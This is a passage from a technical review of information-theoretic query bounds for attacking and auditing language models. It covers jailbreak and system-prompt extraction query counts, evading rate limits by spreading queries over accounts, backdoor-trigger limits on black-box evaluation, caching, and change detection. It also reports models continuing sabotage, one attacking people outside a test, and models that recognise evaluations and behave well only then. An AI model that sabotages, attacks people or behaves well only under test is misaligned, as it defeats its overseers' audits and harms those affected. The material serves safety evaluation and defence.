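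The upper bound holds despite the flaw in its proof. Mutual information is the average divergence of P1 and P0 from their mixture, and a standard lemma given by Scarlett and Cevher shows that replacing the mixture with any other distribution cannot lower this average. Replacing it with P0 gives an average of ½ D(P1‖P0), because the divergence of P0 from itself is zero, and replacing it with P1 gives ½ D(P0‖P1). Each KL divergence is therefore at least twice the mutual information, so the sequential test needs at most about half as many queries as the upper bound states, apart from overshoot.

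The same comparison refutes the lower bound much more generally than Example A does. It applies to any two hypotheses for which the log-likelihood ratio of a single reply is bounded. Once the error rate is small enough for overshoot to be negligible, an attacker using Wald's test needs on average at most about half the queries that Kaneko and Baldwin call the minimum. The gap can be much wider, because KL divergence has no upper limit.

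The number of queries does grow in proportion to log(1/ε) for a given pair of hypotheses, as claimed. However, the claimed constant of proportionality is wrong, and a provider needs the correct one to set a limit.

### When beliefs change between queries

Attackers can choose each prompt based on earlier replies. To account for this, Kaneko and Baldwin calculate the largest mutual information that any prompt offers under the attacker's initial beliefs, and assume that no later query can provide more. But a prompt that reveals little at the start may reveal a lot later.

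Suppose a secret is one of 64 equally likely strings, in four groups of 16. One prompt reveals the group, which gives 2 bits. Four other prompts, one for each group, return the secret if it is in their group and a standard refusal otherwise. Before any other query, one of these prompts gives 1.81 bits on average, because three times out of four it produces only the refusal.

The largest initial value is therefore 2 bits. At 2 bits per query, removing 6 bits of uncertainty would take three queries. An attacker can do it in two by asking for the group and then sending the prompt for that group. The second reply provides 4 bits because the attacker now knows which prompt to send.

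Scarlett and Cevher warn that even if all values of the target are equally likely at the start, they may not be equally likely given the attacker's choice of prompt, since that choice depends on earlier replies, which depend on the target. Naghshvar and Javidi avoid this problem by maximizing over all possible beliefs as well as all prompts. Their lower bound generalizes Burnashev's formula for identifying one of many candidates, so the required accuracy enters through KL divergence rather than mutual information.

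*Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defense against attacks that use reply timing, also handles this step correctly. Its proof bounds the information from each protected query for every prior probability of the hidden bit, not just 1/2.

### Recovering one of many strings

Mutual information does give a useful lower bound when the target has many possible values. For K equally likely strings, Fano's inequality leads to

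N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this result for replies that are independent and identically distributed given T. It is correct in that setting, and it holds for adaptive attacks if I is the maximum over beliefs as well as prompts. Scarlett and Cevher illustrate it with yes-or-no observations. Each carries at most one bit, so identifying one of K hypotheses takes roughly log₂ K observations.

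A random six-digit code, for example, has 19.9 bits of uncertainty. If no query reveals more than half a bit, recovering the code with a 1% error rate takes at least 37 queries. A string of 100 random letters has 470 bits and takes at least 929 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε), provided K is large enough that this is smaller than the original numerator. The replacement is valid but makes the bound much weaker. For the 100 letters it reduces the minimum from 929 queries to 13, so their formula is far too low for long secrets, though it is too high for yes-or-no facts. The condition on K also fails at low error rates (below about 0.2% for K = 1,024), so the bound does not grow with log(1/ε) indefinitely.

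Their extension to continuous targets has a similar gap. For a fixed precision, their lower bound has no log(1/ε) term and approaches a constant as ε shrinks. In the appendix they let the precision shrink along with ε, which brings the logarithm back, but then their upper bound fails. Suppose the target is a "yes" rate that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. One reply has a mutual information of 0.279 bits, so their formula gives about 24 replies, plus a constant, to find the rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. If the rate is near one half, the number needed is about 16,600. Each further decimal place multiplies the number needed by 100 but adds only 12 replies to the formula's estimate.

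*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) applies the valid form of the bound to a different black-box problem, explaining a model's output. Popular explanation methods hide parts of the input at random and record how the output changes, to find the few features that matter. If five out of 50 features matter, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of five, or 21 bits of uncertainty. If each query yields half a bit, no method could reliably find all five with fewer than about 40 queries.

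In experiments, Karakaya and Ercetin found a range of budgets where the best possible decoder succeeds but standard methods fail. They also state their limit for adaptive queries, but like Kaneko and Baldwin, they take the maximum only over queries. This gap does not affect the main application because the methods they study choose their queries in advance.

### Finding a prompt that works

All these bounds apply to an attacker who wants to identify a fixed fact. Many attackers instead want a prompt that produces a forbidden reply, and they don't need to know why it works. The first prompt may succeed before the attacker has learned anything, and an attacker who already has a working prompt needs only one query, so no minimum number of queries based on information can apply to every such search.

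If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p. The probability of failing N times in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, so bringing it down to ε takes

N = ln(1/ε) / ln[1/(1 − p)]

attempts. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, about 229 to reduce the risk of failure to 10%, and about 458 to reduce it to 1%.

This contradicts the sharp transition that Kaneko and Baldwin describe, in which an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries if replies leak almost nothing, but only log(1/ε) if they leak even a little. The number of attempts above already grows with log(1/ε), although the attacker learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. If the task is to identify a fact and replies leak nothing, no number of queries is enough.

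Information from replies can still greatly shorten a search by showing the attacker where to look. Suppose exactly one prompt in a list of 1,000 works. Trying them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. If every failed attempt revealed whether the working prompt was earlier or later in the list than the one just tried, ten attempts would always be enough.

Learning from replies helps an attacker only up to a point when the replies are random. If even the best prompt works only 2% of the time, an attacker who knows everything about the model still needs 50 queries on average to succeed. For a search, a provider therefore needs to know the highest success rate an attacker can reach and how quickly the replies lead to it, neither of which can be determined from the leakage of a single reply.

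### What the experiment measured

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They examined three types of attack. System-prompt leakage recovers the developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaks elicit harmful replies, and relearning recovers text that developers have tried to remove from a model. The attacker saw either the reply alone or the reply with log probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both.

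For each combination, they estimated the leakage and counted the queries the attack needed to succeed, up to a limit of 2,000. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the reply, about a hundred with log probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

If the query count is inversely proportional to leakage, plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the leakage should give a slope of −1. For attacks that adapt to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that only paraphrase the original request, the average slopes lay between −0.32 and 0.26.

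The slopes cannot show that mutual information is the right measure. For close hypotheses, KL divergence is proportional to mutual information, so either would produce a slope of −1. The slopes also cannot test the constant in the formula or its dependence on the error rate.

The definition of success is a more serious problem. In the theorem, T is a fixed fact that influences every reply, but in the experiment it is a label for whether an attempt succeeded. For jailbreaks, an automatic classifier assigns this label from the text of the reply, so the reply and the classifier together determine T. The mutual information is then the entropy of the label, h(p), where p is the success rate.

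Adding log probabilities or reasoning cannot increase that figure, because the attacker sees the text at every disclosure level. If the estimated leakage rises, either the success rate has changed or the label has become easier for the estimator to predict.

Some of the inverse relation would also appear if attackers learned nothing between attempts. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the average count is 1/p and the leakage is h(p). For success rates between one in 1,000 and one in 30, a log-log plot of count against leakage has a slope of about −1.2, which is close to the predicted slope. The flatter slopes for paraphrasing attacks do not settle whether learning explains the relation because, as Kaneko and Baldwin note, those attackers ignore the log probabilities, so revealing them could not reduce the number of queries.

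They estimated the leakage by training a neural network with three methods that each give a lower bound on mutual information, then taking the highest result. They call this conservative, but a provider who wants a guaranteed minimum number of queries needs an upper bound on leakage. If the true leakage is twice the estimate, the calculated minimum is twice as high as it should be.

No adaptive attack fell below the plotted minimum. Underestimated leakage can't explain this result, because it raises the plotted minimum above the correct one. It also makes the attacks look closer to the theoretical limit than they were. A better attack may still fall below a line that every tested attack stayed above.

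The text states that every adaptive slope is statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, but the table gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence against a slope of −1, since about 20 separate regressions would produce at least one p-value that low by chance more often than not. The limit of 2,000 queries affects the results more. If an attack takes 1,000 independent attempts on average, about 14% of runs would reach the limit, and counting those as 2,000 would lower the measured average to about 865.

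The fall from about a thousand queries to a few dozen is still useful evidence because it directly measures how many queries these attacks needed when they could use more information, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. It applies to particular attacks on models from 2024 and 2025, so the factor may be quite different for newer models.

### A slope mistaken for leakage

*Spore* (2026), which presents an attack that extracts private data, builds on Kaneko and Baldwin's bound and estimates the leakage from how fast the attack's error rate falls. If each additional query halves the error rate, the leakage is one bit per query. On GPT-5.4 the estimate was close to 1.5 bits per query, which the paper interprets as a large amount of information.

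When the number of queries is fixed in advance, the slope of the error rate approaches the Chernoff information, not the mutual information, as that number grows. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the other. The mutual information of a reply is 0.92 bits, but the error rate eventually falls by a factor of about five per query, or 2.33 bits. The slope can therefore be 1.5 even for a yes-or-no secret, about which a reply can never provide more than one bit. The measured slope does show that the attack becomes accurate quickly.

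### Rate limits and disclosure

If replies differ as in Example B, a limit of 500 queries per account doesn't protect a yes-or-no fact, even though the formula gives a minimum of 592 queries for a 5% error rate. An attacker needs only 268 queries to reach that error rate with a fixed plan, or about 130 on average with Wald's test, and 500 queries would reduce the error rate to about 1.2%. The attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts, because log-likelihood ratios add up the same way whichever account receives the replies.

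The KL bound gives a valid minimum number of queries only if the provider knows the largest divergence that any prompt can produce, and testing a sample of prompts cannot establish this. Unusual prompts, such as the border inputs described earlier, can reveal thousands of times as much as ordinary ones, so a provider who misses them will calculate a minimum that is far too high.

The bound with log₂ K is more useful for a long random secret, because the attacker may have many bits to recover even if the provider overestimates the leakage per query. MBZUAI suggests that an attacker's best rate of progress is the number of permitted queries times the bits per query. This is a correct limit on how fast an attacker can reduce uncertainty about such a secret, provided the bits per query are a maximum over beliefs and prompts. For a search, the number of attempts determines the risk directly. If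 each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to 100 queries per hour has a 63% chance of succeeding in the first hour.

Some systems limit the divergence by design, so no one has to estimate it. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a way to get a language model's help with private documents while software on the user's side limits how far the private text can shift the probabilities of each answer. With a limit of 4 nats, an observer's chance of guessing a six-digit code from one answer is at most 0.34. This agrees with the data-processing inequality, because a blind guess succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0.34 is roughly the largest p for which kl(p, 10⁻⁶) is at most 4.

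These limits add up over answers about the same document, so the software has to keep a running total for each document. Two answers raise the cap on the probability of a correct guess to about 0.63, and three raise it to about 0.89.

Kaneko and Baldwin also found that making replies less random, by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, reduced the estimated leakage and slowed attacks. This may help against an attacker searching for a particular reply, but it can make a hidden fact easier to identify. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 changes these to about 0.9993 and 0.0007. If the attacker wants the less likely answer, the average number of queries needed to get it rises from 10 to about 1,500. If a hidden fact determines which answer is more likely, as in Example A, the mutual information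 of a reply rises from 0.53 to 0.99 bits, and a single reply leaves little doubt about the fact.

Revealing log probabilities or reasoning cannot slow the best attack, because an attacker can ignore them. How much they speed it up depends on the attack and the model, so a provider has to measure the effect, preferably with attacks designed to use the extra information. The disclosure also helps auditors. A provider could give log probabilities to approved auditors without giving them to every customer, but auditors would then have to check that they receive the same model as everyone else.

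## Rare behaviour, dependent replies and models that recognise a test

Every query budget so far depends on an estimate of how much evidence one reply provides. That amount is tiny when misbehaviour is rare, and smaller still if the model recognises some of the tests. An auditor who treats related replies as independent also counts the same evidence more than once.

### Ruling out a rare behaviour

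Suppose a model produces some forbidden behaviour in a fraction p of its replies under P1 and never under P0. One reply with that behaviour then proves P1, and under P1 getting one takes 1/p queries on average, or 1,000 if p is 0.001.

To accept P0, the auditor needs a run of clean replies that would be improbable under P1. Under P1, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a miss rate of β takes about ln(1/β)/p queries. For p = 0.001, this is 2,995 queries at a 5% miss rate and 4,603 at 1%. An audit of an honest model always uses this full number of queries.

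When P1 is true, D(P1‖P0) is infinite, so the KL bound is zero and can't be used to estimate the wait for a sighting. The divergence in the other direction, D(P0‖P1), is −ln(1 − p), or 0.0010005 nats. With no false alarms, this gives a minimum average of 2,994.2 queries when P0 is true, so no other stopping rule could save even one query on average.

Allowing false alarms barely reduces the number of queries either. Clean replies are never evidence for P1, so the auditor could use a 5% false-alarm allowance only by accusing some honest providers at random, which would reduce the plan from 2,995 queries to 2,943.

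The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models continue an attempt at sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. At a 5% miss rate, ruling out a 7% rate takes only 42 clean replies, and ruling out a 3% rate takes 99. But a model that misbehaves once in a thousand replies has a 74% chance of giving 300 clean replies in a row.

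These figures hold only if the auditor never mistakes a harmless reply for a forbidden one. If an automatic scorer wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, the auditor has to distinguish a rate of 1.1% from 1%. With 5% error rates, that takes at least 57,000 queries on average when the model is honest. Having a person read the flagged replies is much less work, since only about 30 in 2,995 would be flagged.

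### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the model recognises a fraction r of the test prompts and behaves well on all of them. The auditor then sees the behaviour at a rate of p(1 − r) instead of p. The table uses p = 0.001, and its last column shows what happens if the auditor doesn't know about the recognition and keeps to the original plan.

| Share of tests recognised | Observable rate | Queries for a 5% miss rate | Miss rate with 2,995 queries |
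|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 22% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 97% |
| All | 0 | no finite number | 100% |

If the model recognises every test, its replies have the same distribution under both hypotheses. The divergence is then zero, so no statistical test of the replies can distinguish the hypotheses.

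The loss is greater for behaviour that also occurs under P0. If the model in Example B recognises 90% of the tests and answers those according to P0, its "yes" rate under P1 falls from 0.6 to 0.51. This reduces the gap between the P0 and P1 rates to a tenth and the divergence to about a hundredth, so the average number of queries rises from 132 to about 13,200. The same happens when a provider serves the substitute model on only some requests.

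The formula p(1 − r) also assumes that recognition is independent from one query to the next. If the prompt alone determines whether the model recognises the test, repeating a recognised prompt will never reveal the behaviour. If an auditor repeats ten prompts, each with a 90% chance of being recognisable, there is a 35% chance that the model recognises all ten and the auditor learns nothing from the repeats.

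AISI (2026) investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against people outside a security test, and found that newer Anthropic models more often mention that they may be under test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, and Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The researchers think its improvement over earlier models may partly reflect greater awareness of being evaluated, which generally led models not to attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. A clean record like Opus 5.5's could mean a low p or a high r, and the count of clean replies cannot separate the two.

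The replays also show that the type of query matters. Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would cause harm, yet it continued the attack in every sample. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have learned little about what the model does during a long task.

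Test recognition weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, partly because some models produce such statements in real use too. If a model misclassifies a fraction s of real requests as tests and behaves well on those, its real rate of misbehaviour is p(1 − s). Test results then understate that rate only to the extent that r exceeds s.

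### Srivastava's bound on trigger exposure

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that is unsafe only on certain inputs, called triggers. A trigger makes up at most a fraction ε of test prompts but at least a fraction δ of prompts in real use. L is the difference in average harm between trigger and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor sends m random test prompts and estimates the average harm in real use. The theorem states that, for the worse of a safe and an unsafe model, the expected error of any estimate is at least

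(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The product mε is the trigger exposure, the largest number of triggers the auditor can expect to meet. When mε is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5/24 of δL. A short argument gives a slightly stronger bound.

1. The safe and unsafe models reply identically outside the triggers. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m prompts is a trigger and the auditor sees the same replies from either model.
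2. The auditor must then give the same estimate for both. Their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.
3. The error for the worse model is at least this average, so the bound holds with δL/2 in place of δL/4.

Srivastava's proof loses the factor of two because it counts an error only when the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint.

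If triggers make up one test prompt in 1,000 but half of real use, and always cause the maximum harm, Srivastava's formula gives an error of at least 0.113 after 100 prompts. After 2,995 prompts the lower bound falls to 0.006, because the auditor has probably seen a trigger by then. A separate theorem states that finding a trigger with 95% probability requires 2,996 prompts, but its proof shows only that 2,996 are enough. The exact minimum is 2,995.

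The main theorem assumes that test prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that the auditor sees only outputs, and that the two models are identical outside the triggers. Srivastava also assumes that every reply to a trigger distinguishes the unsafe model from the safe one. The bound holds without this last assumption because less distinctive replies only make the auditor's task harder. If the behaviour shows in a fraction c of replies to triggers, the auditor sees misbehaviour at a rate of cε. Test recognition is a case of this in which the trigger is any prompt the model doesn't recognise as a test, so ε = 1 − r, c = p, and the rate is again p(1 − r).

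To cover auditors who choose each prompt based on earlier replies, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. Each new prompt then has the same small chance of being a trigger, however the auditor chooses it. But the triggers are on average just as rare in real use, so the guaranteed error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε). To make triggers common in real use but still impossible to find in tests, Srivastava relies on a cryptographic assumption and a secret the auditor lacks.

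The easiest assumption to challenge is that the auditor has no access to prompts from real use. If half of all real prompts are triggers, an auditor who replays five real prompts has a 97% chance of including at least one trigger. Replaying prompts fails if the model responds to something the auditor can't copy, such as the account or the surrounding conversation. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

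### Replies that depend on one another

Wald's query counts assume independent replies. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that language models in use should be treated as dependent processes. Users adapt their prompts to earlier replies, tools feed their results back into the conversation, and updates change the model, so the distribution of each reply can depend on everything before it.

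Caching can push error rates far above their targets. Suppose a provider stores the first reply to a prompt and returns it whenever the prompt recurs. In Example B, a stored "yes" leads the auditor to accept P1 after 17 queries. The first reply alone determines the verdict, so the false-alarm rate is 50% and the miss rate 40%, although both targets were 5%. Even if the provider returns each reply only twice, both error rates rise to about 19%, ignoring overshoot, because the auditor counts the evidence from each independent reply twice.

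A shared conversation has a similar effect if the model tends to repeat its previous answer. Suppose it does so half the time and otherwise answers afresh. The long-run "yes" rate stays the same, but the total has three times the variance. In the Brownian approximation, the error rates of the 5% test rise to about 27%.

Near-duplicate prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If an auditor sends paraphrases in groups of ten, and replies within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average reply is 2.8 times as large as for independent replies. The 265 queries of the fixed plan then provide about as much evidence as 95 independent queries.

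When replies depend on each other, Wald's limits on the error rates hold only if the auditor can calculate the probability of each reply given the earlier ones. With those probabilities, a stored reply has a likelihood ratio of one and adds no evidence to the total. Even then, the formula for the expected number of queries and the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem may not hold, because the average evidence can change from one reply to the next.

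Betting tests do not solve the caching problem. Their null hypothesis has to hold for each reply given the earlier ones. Once a "yes" is cached, the next reply is certain to be "yes", which violates a null of "at most 50% yes".

Opening a new session for every query removes the influence of earlier conversation, as long as the provider keeps no memory between sessions. It does not prevent caching, which the auditor can check for by sending some prompts twice. In Example B, two independent replies agree about half the time, so ten agreements in ten pairs would be strong evidence that the replies in a pair are not independent.

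Drawing each prompt at random from a large pool makes exact repeats rare. It also makes the replies independent and identically distributed, provided that the model stays the same and each reply depends only on its own prompt. Wald's guarantees then apply to the average "yes" rate over the pool, which the auditor has to know under both hypotheses. If the whole pool looks artificial, random selection does not make the prompts harder to recognise as tests.

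### When the model changes during the audit

Unannounced changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. They also cite three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran with modified system prompts.

If a provider switches models partway through an audit, neither hypothesis describes the whole series of replies, so α and β no longer give the chance of a wrong verdict. Suppose the provider in Example B is honest for 300 queries and then switches. A two-sided test will usually have cleared it before the switch. A one-sided test is still running, but its total has fallen to about −6.1 nats, so it needs another 453 queries on average to reach the 5% threshold, compared with 149 for a test that starts at the switch.

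The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero. After each reply, with log-likelihood ratio Zₙ, the new total is

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Zₙ),

and the auditor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. This is equivalent to starting a new one-sided test at every query and following whichever has the most evidence. Good behaviour in the past therefore earns the provider no credit against later evidence.

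A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so the auditor controls the average run length, which is the average number of queries before a false alarm. For an average run length of 10,000 in Example B, ignoring overshoot, the threshold is about 5.35 nats. The test then detects a switch after about 216 queries on average if the total is at zero when the switch happens. This is the worst case, because a higher total would already be closer to the threshold.

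Ramdas notes that George Moustakides proved CUSUM exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, which takes the worst case over the time of the change and the earlier observations. The result applies when the auditor knows both distributions and the replies are independent. For composite hypotheses, Ramdas gives conditions under which a detector with an average run length of at least γ has a worst-case delay close to ln γ divided by the best achievable growth rate when γ is large.

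At ordinary values of γ, that formula overestimates the delay in Example B. For γ = 10,000 it gives 458 queries, about twice the actual delay of CUSUM. Setting the threshold at ln γ, or 9.21 nats, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000, but the actual average is about 490,000 and the delay rises to about 408 queries. An auditor who can simulate replies under P0 can shorten the delay by calibrating the threshold instead.

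A detector can also have a long average run length and still raise frequent early alarms. One that raises a false alarm at the first query half the time, and otherwise waits for about 20,000 queries, still averages about 10,000. Ramdas therefore also requires the chance of a false alarm within n queries to be at most n/γ. With γ = 10,000, at most 1% of honest providers would be accused within 100 queries.

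Restarted betting tests can detect changes even when replies are not independent. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, use one to decide when a system that repeatedly revises its own instructions should stop. In each round, the system compares a proposed revision with the current version on a fixed set of tasks. The null hypothesis is that the expected gain, given everything so far, is still at least one percentage point. The test starts a new bet in every round and stops the system when any bet's capital reaches 1/δ. The rounds may depend on each other, but the task results within a round must be independent given the earlier rounds and the proposed revision.

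On the SearchQA question set, their method stopped after four rounds instead of 40 and used 91.6% fewer tokens. The version it returned answered 82.43% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.00% for the full run. With δ = 0.05, the method guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, which is half the length of the full run. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of a false alarm over the run to 5%.

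Large monitoring projects often use thresholds without a formal guarantee. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. It compared each endpoint's latest 24 samples with the 24 before them, and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. A high threshold makes sense because, with roughly half a million hourly checks, even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per check would produce about 500 false alarms. Comparing adjacent windows suits sudden changes, but a model that drifts slowly over several weeks could escape detection because both windows would move together.

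After an alarm, the auditor can't continue with the old test. Xie notes that guarantees calibrated before a change may need to be suspended and rebuilt for the new conditions. For an audit, that means collecting a new reference sample and resetting the total to zero.
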